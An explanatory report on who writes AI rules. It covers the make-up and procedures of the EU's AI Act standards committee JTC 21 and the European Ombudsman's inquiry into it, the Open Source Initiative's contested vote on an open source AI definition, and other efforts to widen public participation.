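Compulsory checks on every use of AI would be impractical because there are far more uses than evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues accept this and would require an IVO only where the possible harm is serious and existing oversight cannot deal with it. Legislators would decide which uses qualify, so that evaluators could not create work for themselves. It would be sensible to start with decisions that are hard to reverse or appeal, such as refusing someone a job or cutting off their benefits.

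## Who writes AI standards, and who is missing?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible, but it gives few details. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and anyone who follows them is legally presumed to comply with the EU law they support. A committee called JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

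The EU has left technical details to standards since 1985. BEUC, which represents consumer groups, says in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that this system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades but is ill-equipped for the risks of AI. Earlier standards mostly dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

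Companies may comply in other ways, but in practice the standard can be their only option. Most suppliers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so the standard largely determines what they check. JTC 21's standards for the Act cover high-risk systems, while the Code of Practice has a similar role for general-purpose models.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through these steps:

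| Step | Who can speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission requests a standard | Officially recognised consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations, which the Commission consults | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC then accept the request |
| Experts draft it in working groups | Experts from companies, consultancies, universities and civil society; Commission officials as observers | The experts, by consensus |
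| National bodies put the draft out for public comment | Anyone, through a national body | JTC 21 considers the comments |
| National bodies hold a formal vote | Members of each country's committee, while it settles its position | The national bodies |
| The Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Commission officials | The Commission |
| Someone objects after the citation | Member states and the European Parliament | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation |

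The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. The European Files lists the request's ten subjects, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In 2025, the Commission replaced that request with one that matched the final law.

Experts may have the most influence at the start of drafting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. Consumer groups rarely have a policy on testing software to submit.

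EU law gives four organisations a right to take part in setting standards, but no vote. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC trade unions, ECOS environmental groups and SBS small businesses. None of the four specifically represents people who face AI in court or when they claim asylum. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children, also take part, but without this legal right. Members of the public can comment on a finished draft, but to see the discussions behind it they have to join a national standards body, which generally charges a fee.

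The European Commission had seven officials registered as observers in early 2026. They explain the law and point out problems but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their structure and level of detail. The Commission will also do the final assessment itself. For earlier laws it used the consultancy EY, which has staff in JTC 21 and works for technology companies, so leaving EY out removed a conflict of interest.

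### International standards

JTC 21 draws partly on international standards. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have their own AI committee, SC 42, and CEN and CENELEC have agreed to prioritise international work when it meets European needs. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO's, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC's. Corporate Europe Observatory found from JTC 21's own progress chart that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies.

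People who edit the international text can therefore influence the European one without attending any JTC 21 meetings. The four recognised organisations have no automatic seat at ISO or IEC. Camille Dornier, who used to follow the work for BEUC, said that even with a seat, the organisations would need twice the resources.

The dispute over quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems up to the required level, shows how much it matters who writes the standards. An expert who sat on both committees said that large American companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Critics objected that the standard dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The standard also used "risk" to mean risk to the organisation,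 so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people on the committee suspected that companies wanted the delay, but offered no proof. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable, and on 19 October 2026 it announced the citation of a separate European standard, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

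This is fairly good evidence that large companies don't simply get the standards they want. The Commission's power to refuse a citation probably helped the critics, because a standard without one is much less useful to companies. But the critics still had to argue for over a year about a text that others had written. The Commission also expects some international standards to be suitable, partly because European experts helped write them.

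### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and checked sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

| Who they work for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
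| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |

The remaining fifth belonged to none of these groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

Before publishing, the campaigners put their figures to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search had missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the industry share would be 39%. If all of them did, it would be about 68%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but the count alone cannot establish that industry had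 a majority.

Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some JTC 21 members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems too confident, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on it, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. The Commission still accepted the main finding at the time, acknowledging that "the industry still represents the majority of participants".

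A year later the European Commission gave a different answer, citing a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many experts had replied, and the results are on a platform closed to outsiders. The Commission also said it had no official statistics of its own.

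The two counts may conflict less than they seem. Company employees made up only 38% of the campaigners' sample, and adding consultants produced the majority. If self-employed consultants described themselves as "independents" in the questionnaire, the two counts would have put them on opposite sides. Outsiders cannot determine whom those consultants represent, because consultants do not have to name their clients publicly. The questionnaire also groups civil society with others, so civil society's own share could still be about 9%.

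### Who holds the votes

JTC 21's membership matters less in the formal vote, where each country's standards body follows the position its own committee has agreed. Some of these bodies publish lists of their members. Kroet, in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, puts the corporate share of members at 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The UK still takes part although it has left the EU, and two of the 89 people on its committee came from civil society.

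A company with offices in several countries can join the committee in each of them, while a small German firm can usually join only the German one. One expert, who asked not to be named, recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. That is one person's anecdote, but Dornier also described seeing an employee speak up for a comment by a colleague from another country.

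Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, so Microsoft did not control those delegations' votes. But a well-prepared head can influence that position beforehand and present it with more or less enthusiasm. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university had hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting a meeting probably matters much less than having time to prepare for it.

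Head counts can also overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, adding a few civil society members would change little unless they had time to draft.

### What it takes to participate

For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money, and many were frustrated. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the ETUC, said that attending the meetings while also collecting her side's views was a full-time job.

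The EU pays the four recognised organisations to take part in standards work. The ETUC gets an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, but this has to cover every kind of product, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but that they still had trouble with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills. Outsiders who do not belong to one of the four typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

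Newcomers also need to know the procedures. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, while some other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. Someone who does not know when to comment or which group is handling a clause can miss the chance to change it, even if their point is right.

Confidentiality makes it harder to get outside help. CEN and CENELEC's rules are against sharing working documents outside the bodies involved, so a union expert presumably can't send a draft clause to a discrimination lawyer who is not a member. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation if that information is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes this as a flat ban, but the European Commission quotes the full sentence, which includes the limit. Such a rule is fairly common in meetings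 where people want to speak freely. The minutes are not public either, so the limit helps outsiders little.

Finished standards are usually behind a paywall, because standards bodies earn money by selling them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The ruling should help people read the rules once they apply, but it does not open the drafting process to more people.

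The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that the work requires people who know how AI systems are built, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, and standards don't protect anyone if engineers can't carry them out. For the same reason, the Commission rejected the strict rules it applies to its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. AI companies could not take part under such a rule.

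This is a reason to let companies take part, but not to hide which ones do. JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer and each consultant's clients without losing anyone's technical knowledge. Some consultants might leave rather than identify their clients, which would be a real loss, though perhaps a small one if those clients could openly send their own representatives.

### How much bias is acceptable?

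The AI Act uses words like "acceptable" but leaves open how much risk or bias that allows. Standards therefore deal with more than measurements, so it matters more who writes them.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women meet the employer's criteria. The software shortlists 30 men and 24 women, all of them qualified. Two reasonable tests of fairness then give different answers:

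| Test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified applicants on the shortlist | 30 of 50, or 60% | 24 of 40, or 60% |
| Share of all applicants on the shortlist | 30 of 100, or 30% | 24 of 100, or 24% |

The software treats qualified men and women alike, but a woman who applies is a fifth less likely to reach the shortlist. To shortlist 30 women as well as 30 men, it would have to pick 75% of the qualified women and only 60% of the qualified men. As long as it shortlists only qualified people, it can't both treat qualified men and women alike and give all male and female applicants the same chance. An engineer can calculate these figures but can't use them to determine which test should count, or whether a gap of six percentage points is too large. The employer's criteria might also be unfair, for example if they penalise people who took time off to raise children.

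A committee can avoid this choice by standardising the procedure. It might require the company to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it, without setting a limit on bias. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the campaigners' investigation, acknowledged that such standards make it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every step and still sell a system that harms people.

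Gornet found that standards bodies tend to avoid hard choices about values. They keep their standards general, so the standards may just repeat the ethical principles and legal requirements they were meant to make precise. If a standard sets no limit on bias in hiring software, the company that sells the software would usually decide how much is acceptable, because most suppliers assess themselves.

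The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, recommends that the Commission use its power to write "common specifications" on safety and rights where the standards fall short. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Public bodies would then make the value judgements, which seems right for a question like discrimination, but they would still need technical advice, much of it from companies. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

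Gornet suggests writing standards for particular uses of AI. A standard for hiring software could specify the test to use and the limit to meet, whereas one that also has to cover medical devices and border control can hardly be so specific. But this approach would require many more standards, and civil society already struggles to follow the existing ones.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

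The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the standards would involve discretionary choices about safety and rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

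In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results, but it resisted publishing more. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling on public access does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

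The legal argument is reasonable, since a draft binds nobody, but under it the public has a right to read a standard only after the vote. The public comment stage partly makes up for this. People who see a draft then can object to a weak limit on bias, but they can't find out who argued for it or which alternatives the experts rejected.

Anjinho was not satisfied either. In April, she pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had never decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

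Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made suggestions, which it is free to reject. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 represents the people its standards affect.

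The Commission still has time to act on her suggestions, because much of the work seems unfinished. EN 18286 appears to be the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, and it covers only one of the ten subjects in the original request. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and for others to August 2028.

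## How did the Open Source Initiative involve the public in defining open source AI?

The Open Source Initiative let anyone volunteer or comment on drafts when it wrote its definition of open source AI (OSAID), and it published the votes online with each voter's initials. This process was much more open than that of the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, which keeps its membership list and minutes private. The openness allowed an outsider to find a serious counting error, but it did not prevent a bitter dispute over the result.

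### A deadline and a hired facilitator

The Open Source Initiative began in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. It says it first proposed to consult people throughout 2024 and finish in 2025. Its partners thought this was too slow, because companies were already misusing the term and EU regulators might write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also wanted a definition that some existing systems would meet, and that had support from people who build, deploy and use AI and from people affected by it.

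At the start of 2023, the Open Source Initiative had only two full-time employees and a small budget, according to its account, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*. That autumn it hired Mer Joyce, who runs a consultancy called Do Big Good, to lead a "co-design" process, in which people affected by a decision help make it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, paid for worldwide outreach.

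The board identified six kinds of stakeholder:

- System creators build AI systems or parts of them.
- Licence creators write the legal terms or check that people follow them.
- Regulators write the rules that govern licences and systems.
- Licensees want to study, use, change or share a system.
- End users only want what the system produces, such as a student who asks a chatbot for help.
- Subjects feel a system's effects without choosing to use it, such as someone whose loan application it rejects.

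Everyone who volunteered got a role. Some volunteers answered public calls on the Initiative's forum and mailing list. Joyce and a colleague recruited others from groups that such projects often miss, including Women in Machine Learning and Data Science in Accra, Ghana. Rahmat Akintola, who runs that group's programmes, joined a working group and later presented the definition at a large AI conference in Dakar.

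The Open Source Initiative reported that more than half of the working groups' members were people of colour, 30% were Black, 75% were born outside the United States and 25% were women, trans or nonbinary. Stefano Maffulli, its executive director at the time, gave slightly higher figures in All Things Open's *For the good of us all*, where he said 37% were Black and 28% were women or nonbinary. The Initiative's final report covers a larger pool of more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries, over 30% of whom were women, trans or nonbinary.

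The final report also estimates that 31% of the volunteers developed open source AI, 46% deployed it, 90% were end users and nearly all were subjects. The last estimate is not very informative because it counts anyone whose data AI developers have used, which probably includes almost everyone with an internet connection. Few if any of the working groups' members seem to have come from organisations that represent rejected loan applicants or others in their position.

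### Workshops, working groups and drafts

In late 2023, participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms of open source software (to use, study, modify and share it) to AI. Their wording is still in the definition. Only people who could travel could take part, and after complaints about this, the Initiative moved most of the work online.

Early in 2024 the Open Source Initiative set up four working groups, each of which examined one system that its makers described as open. The systems were the language models Llama 2, Pythia and BLOOM, and OpenCV, a software library for analysing images. Members voted on whether people needed each component of a system, such as the weights or the training data, to exercise each of the four freedoms, so a member could cast up to four votes for one component.

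Joyce added up the votes and put the results into draft 0.0.6 in March. Three more numbered drafts came out by August, and a release candidate was ready in early October. Anyone could comment on the drafts or post on the forum, and Maffulli held 21 online town halls between January and October. Volunteers also tried out the drafts on 13 AI systems.

Training data was the most contentious subject, so the Initiative invited 18 specialists from 15 countries to a workshop on it in Paris on 10 and 11 October. By then the release candidate was out and the launch was less than three weeks away. The specialists could advise on how to share data, but it was too late for them to have much say in whether the definition should require sharing. The workshop's white paper appeared in January 2025, with a participant list published by Open Future (2025).

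The board adopted version 1.0, and the Initiative released it on 28 October 2024. The Initiative's wider membership did not vote on it, which the critic Sam Johnston complained about in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024).

### How votes became requirements

Joyce's counting rule compared each component's votes with μ, the average number of votes per component. A component with more than 2μ votes was "required", one with 1.5μ to 2μ was "likely required", one with 0.5μ to μ was "likely not required", and one with fewer than 0.5μ was "not required".

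The Initiative's published account of the rule leaves out the band from μ to 1.5μ. Joyce labelled components in this band, including training data, "maybe required" in the Initiative's *Report on working group recommendations*.

Here is an invented example with six components and 60 votes, so that μ is 10:

| Component | Votes | Band | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 21 | More than 2μ | Required |
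| Code to run the model | 16 | 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required |
| Training data | 11 | μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required |
| Research paper | 6 | 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required |
| Model card | 4 | Less than 0.5μ | Not required |
| Sample outputs | 2 | Less than 0.5μ | Not required |

The votes left open how to treat "maybe", and draft 0.0.6 treated it as "not required". Joyce explained on the forum that the votes dropped off sharply below "likely required", so "this felt like a reasonable place to draw the line". The Initiative's final report calls the choice arbitrary. The choice was meant to test whether a definition that did not require training data would include systems like Llama 2.

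Oddly, the rule's result depends partly on how finely somebody has divided up the list. If the list in the example had six more components that nobody voted for, the same 60 votes would be spread over 12 components, μ would fall to 5, and training data would become "required" with the same 11 votes.

Adding up votes for the four freedoms also gives a low total to any component that matters for only one of them. In the Pythia group, four of the five members thought people needed the training data to study the model, but none thought they needed it to use, modify or share the model. Training data therefore got 4 of a possible 20 votes. But the definition guarantees all four freedoms, so a component that people need for any one of them should arguably be required.

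### The tally for training data

The Initiative originally counted 20 votes for training data. In September 2024 Johnston, a Debian developer who was working on an open source AI project, recounted them by hand and got 28, as he reported in the discussion under the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*. The working groups' own reports support his figures:

| Working group | Members | Members with ties to the system | Votes that data is needed to study it | All votes for training data |
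|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Pythia | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| BLOOM | 9 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| OpenCV | 9 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 7 | 15 | 28 |

(The table leaves out Maffulli, who convened the Llama 2 group and apparently voted in it.)

The eight votes were missing because negative votes from the Llama 2 group cancelled positive votes from the other groups when Joyce combined the results. Members of the Llama 2 group could vote −1 if they thought a component was unnecessary. Joyce then dropped this option because it made voting too complicated, so the other three groups never had it. The Initiative acknowledged the error in *We heard you*, apologised and agreed to count every −1 as 0.

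The Initiative says the correction did not change the result, and Johnston's totals support this. They come to 529 votes for 27 components, which makes μ about 19.6 and 1.5μ about 29.4. With 28 votes, training data was still "maybe required", just below the next band. The Initiative's own list merged some of these components, leaving 22. On that list μ would be roughly 24, and training data would be further below the next band.

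Johnston also objected that the code for training, validation and testing got only 25 votes and was required anyway. This comparison is misleading because the Llama 2 and Pythia groups voted on training code separately. Adding their 13 votes gives 38, well above the count for training data.

So the recount did not show that members had voted to require training data, but they had not ruled it out either, since about half thought people needed the data to study a system. The Initiative decided to change "maybe" to "no", so the final text requires a detailed description of the data but not the data itself. Maffulli said on the forum that the split vote had only supplied a working hypothesis, which the Initiative then tested on real systems.

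### Did developers vote on their own models?

Joyce wrote that each group included one or two people who had created or advised on the system, because the groups needed their technical knowledge. All members took part in a personal capacity. Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group, two people from EleutherAI were in the Pythia group, and two from OpenCV were in the group on their own software.

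Meta's part drew the most anger. Johnston says that one of the two Meta employees who took part, a lawyer, voted against requiring data at every opportunity. Those votes would have mattered a great deal under the original count, because they also cancelled votes from people in other groups, but they matter much less after the correction. Even without any of the Llama 2 group's votes, training data would still be "maybe required" on the Initiative's list of 22 components.

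Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, was a larger source of negative votes than the Meta employees. Johnston found that he had cancelled 49 votes across all components and cast 25. Zacchiroli was astonished, because he had consistently voted to require training data for studying and modifying a model. He had not checked Johnston's analysis, but said that if his votes had hurt his own cause, "the chosen voting system was nonsense". It seems more likely that members misunderstood the ballot than that Meta rigged it.

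Some people questioned the choice of systems as well. Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, was puzzled that the Initiative would study Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences were too restrictive to qualify as open source. He would have expected it to look at Mistral's models, which had an approved licence. Maffulli replied that the licences were irrelevant because the groups were there to identify components, and that he wanted a variety of systems. He doubted that studying more systems would teach the Initiative anything new, and the deadline left little time to do so.

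### Can a vote answer the question?

Johnston thought voting was the wrong method even with an accurate count. He wrote that "you can't vote butter out of a pound cake" and expect it to work. He preferred the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under that approach, a majority is not enough. The group has to consider each serious objection and explain why other considerations outweigh it.

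Maffulli answered that co-design "was not supposed to be democratic" and was meant to represent a wide range of interests. He also agreed that the votes did not show a consensus. That is a reasonable defence of using the votes as advice, but in his article for All Things Open he described the process as "building consensus", which is harder to reconcile with a group that had split evenly on its most important question. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *OSI AI* that any consensus was "already dead on the record" given the public controversy before the launch.

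Zacchiroli gave the most convincing account of what happened. He considered the decision on training data political and thought the Initiative was entitled to make it, but he asked the Initiative not to claim that the working groups had agreed. He later endorsed the definition anyway.

### The argument over training data

Critics say that a model's training data is its source code, or at least a large part of it. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source software and co-founded the Initiative, told Cassel that the old definition could simply be applied to AI, including the data. He called the new one "less than Open Source". In 2024, a developer wrote on a Debian mailing list that without data there is no trust, security or freedom.

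A researcher gave a practical example in the discussion of Johnston's *The Missing Third Leg*. If you change a model's training method, retrain it on other data because the original data is secret, and get better results, you can't tell whether the method or the data caused the improvement.

Maffulli's main reply was legal. EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted text that they may not redistribute, so requiring them to publish it would keep open source models from using it. It would also rule out open source models trained on private medical records. He argued that big companies would cope better with such a rule than small ones. The Free Software Foundation accepts that there can be good moral reasons for keeping medical data private. It would still call a model trained on that data non-free, but allows that using the model might be ethically excusable.

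The two sides disagree about models such as Pythia, whose training dataset is no longer officially available, although copies still circulate. A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* asked what Pythia, one of the most transparent models, would count as if the definition required data. Johnston thinks a model should lose its open source status when its data disappears, just as a version of Linux would if its source code went offline. But anyone may legally put open source code back online, which is often not true of a dataset full of other people's writing.

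Several participants suggested two labels as a compromise, one for systems that come with their data and a lesser one for those that don't. Zacchiroli favoured this, as did Shuji Sado, who has promoted open source in Japan since 1998. Two labels would have reflected the split in the working groups fairly well, but the Initiative kept a single one. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the final text in BigDATAwire (2024), warning that a "pristine kind of gold standard" that no developer met could backfire.

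### Sponsors

Johnston came to see the definition as "the result of corporate capture" and named Cisco and Google among the Initiative's sponsors. A forum post in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* argued that the Initiative's position suited Google. The Initiative's *Report from Pythia working group* lists Justin Colannino as a Microsoft employee, and he was also on the Initiative's board by September 2024.

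None of the critics produced evidence that a sponsor had asked for a definition that does not require developers to release their datasets, though such a definition suits companies that want to keep theirs secret. The grant for the co-design work came from a charity. Meta didn't get what it wanted, since Llama 2 did not meet the definition. Its spokesperson Faith Eischen said "there is no single open source AI definition", as quoted in OODA Loop's *open source ai must reveal its training data per new osi definition*. Some companies complained that the process moved too fast for them to agree on an official position.

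### Complaints from dissenters

Julia Ferraioli, an open source AI strategist at Amazon Web Services, left the Initiative over how people had behaved during the process. She said she had been called a liar and an enemy of open source and told to keep quiet, according to heise online's *AI definition*. The article does not identify who said these things or whether they worked for the Initiative. Another participant recalled asking for a written account of the process and people's roles in late 2023, when discussion was still on a closed mailing list, and being told that transparency about the process was not a priority.

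Johnston says the Initiative asked him to post less often. In its *We heard you* message, the Initiative had complained about "repetitive posts" and asked people to keep their concerns short. Johnston revealed the counting error in a reply to that message, about seven months after the votes. He was persistent, and a few prolific posters can make a forum tiring for everyone else, but the error might never have been found if people had posted less.

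In its final report, the Initiative lists the complaint that the process was "not democratic and ultimately unfair", but does not answer it. It admits that the fast pace sometimes got in the way of consensus and that people misunderstood the vote. It also regrets accepting feedback only in public, which put some stakeholders at a disadvantage. For future work, it recommends more time and a clearer plan from the start, but it does not include harassment among its lessons.

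### Reception since 2024

At launch the Initiative listed as supporters 21 organisations, including Mozilla, Bloomberg and EleutherAI, and 13 individuals, eight of whom had been in the working groups. The Initiative had aimed for at least five representatives from each of its six stakeholder groups. The list has only two organisations under "subjects" and no heading for regulators or licence creators, so readers can't tell whether the Initiative met that target.

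Some organisations supported the definition without adopting it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed body that certifies open technology, was one of the two organisations under "subjects", but Cassel reported that it planned to keep requiring open training data for its own certification. Mozilla, another early supporter, published its own framework for open source AI in *A New Approach to Open Source AI* in August 2026.

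Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy ran for the Initiative's board in 2025 to get the definition repealed, and Fontana also ran in opposition to it. Shortly before counting the votes, the Initiative told candidates that they had to sign its board agreement first. Previously, only the winners had signed it. FOSS Force (2025) described this as a way to exclude or silence the two men, though its writer had openly taken their side. Petitioners asked the Initiative to recognise only its original software definition, Slashdot reported. In May 2025, Debian developers were drafting rival proposals for their own vote, including one stating that training data is not source code.

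The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) seems to have had little legal influence so far. In August 2026, *Europe and Open Source AI* recommended that the EU make OSAID a condition for funding, which suggests that the EU had not yet done so.

The Open Source Initiative had promised that a committee would review the definition every quarter. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes a series of public meetings on the definition's future, the first of which took place in autumn 2026, two years after the launch. On 1 December the Initiative's website still listed version 1.0 as the current definition, so developers can still meet it without releasing their training data.

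## What else has been tried to widen participation, and did it give people influence?

Besides the Open Source Initiative's public votes, organisations have tried at least four ways of letting more people help to write AI rules and tests. In all four, somebody else had the final say:

| Procedure | Who could join | What they could change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support inside the European standards committee JTC 21 | People from a national standards body or a recognised organisation | Draft standards, by commenting and arguing in working groups | National standards bodies, by vote |
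| Consultation on the EU's Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society and universities | Three drafts, in meetings and in writing | Thirteen experts whom the Commission appointed |
| NIST's "zero drafts" | Anyone who sent comments | The choice of topic, an outline and a draft | NIST, then private-sector standards committees |
| Joint testing by government institutes | Ten institutes | Tasks, translations and analysis | The institutes that led each exercise |

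Participants are easy to count, but it is much harder to show that they changed anything. Showing influence would take a record of what a participant asked for, the text before and after the request, and some reason to think that others did not already want the same change.

### Help inside JTC 21

The European Commission's first request for AI standards, in May 2023, required CEN and CENELEC to help the relevant groups take part effectively. JTC 21 therefore set up a task group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter tells outsiders what the committee is working on, according to CEN-CENELEC. The Commission also requires a report every six months on how the two bodies have helped small businesses and civil society take part.

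The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) announced in April that Cezara Popovici of the consumer group ANEC and Philippe Saint-Aubin of the trade union confederation ETUC would co-chair the task group. The group surveyed JTC 21's participants about their interests, experience and available time, then proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive. The December issue mentions these proposals but doesn't describe them, so its readers can't tell whether JTC 21 adopted any.

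ANEC created its own task force in 2025 with money from the European AI & Society Fund. It recruited nine consumer experts from eight countries, trained them in Brussels that April and introduced them to officials from the AI Office. The experts were to work in their national committees as well as in JTC 21. This was sensible because the national bodies hold the votes, but the task force could reach fewer than a quarter of the 34 countries with members in CEN and CENELEC.

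ANEC also set out to produce a checklist for judging whether a draft standard protects fundamental rights. Civil society groups could use it when a draft goes out for public comment, and it should help groups that have never read a technical standard.

Unlike other participants, the recognised organisations have the right to attach a favourable or unfavourable opinion to a draft, which the national bodies see while they vote. The opinion does not count towards the result. At a January 2026 seminar, the ETUC called this right "nice to have" but said that it had "limited teeth" and that the ETUC seldom used it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). The ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee all its standards work, on subjects from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. It described the system as "pay to play", since a company can earn back what it spends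 on standards by selling products and a union can't.

In June 2025 a task force of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reviewed two draft AI standards and sent joint comments to JTC 21 (CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*). Both drafts received many comments, which the working group reviewed in meetings. There seems to be no public record of which union comments it accepted. This is hard to check because the committee's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from comparing successive working drafts.

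ANEC had named the definition of "unwanted bias" as one of the important decisions working groups would make, and one public description of a draft is discouraging. In December 2025, the newsletter described the planned standard on bias as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. If that were the whole definition, a company could exclude a bias by not objecting to it. But the standard was unfinished, and the word "including" leaves room for other kinds of bias. ANEC's experts could reasonably claim some influence if the final text also covers bias that the people affected do not want.

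### A thousand participants and thirteen experts

Work on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including model developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups (European Commission). The AI Office divided the work among four groups and chose their chairs and vice-chairs from interested independent experts. In each of the three drafting rounds, participants could comment at a meeting or send written comments within two weeks (European Commission).

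There were too many participants for much discussion. If they had divided evenly among the four groups and each had spoken for two minutes, one round of comments would have taken each group more than eight hours. Most participants therefore had to comment in writing and rely on the experts to read the comments and choose among them.

The AI Office invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs at every stage of drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in addition to the meetings that everyone could attend. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs were planning to invite civil society organisations too, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

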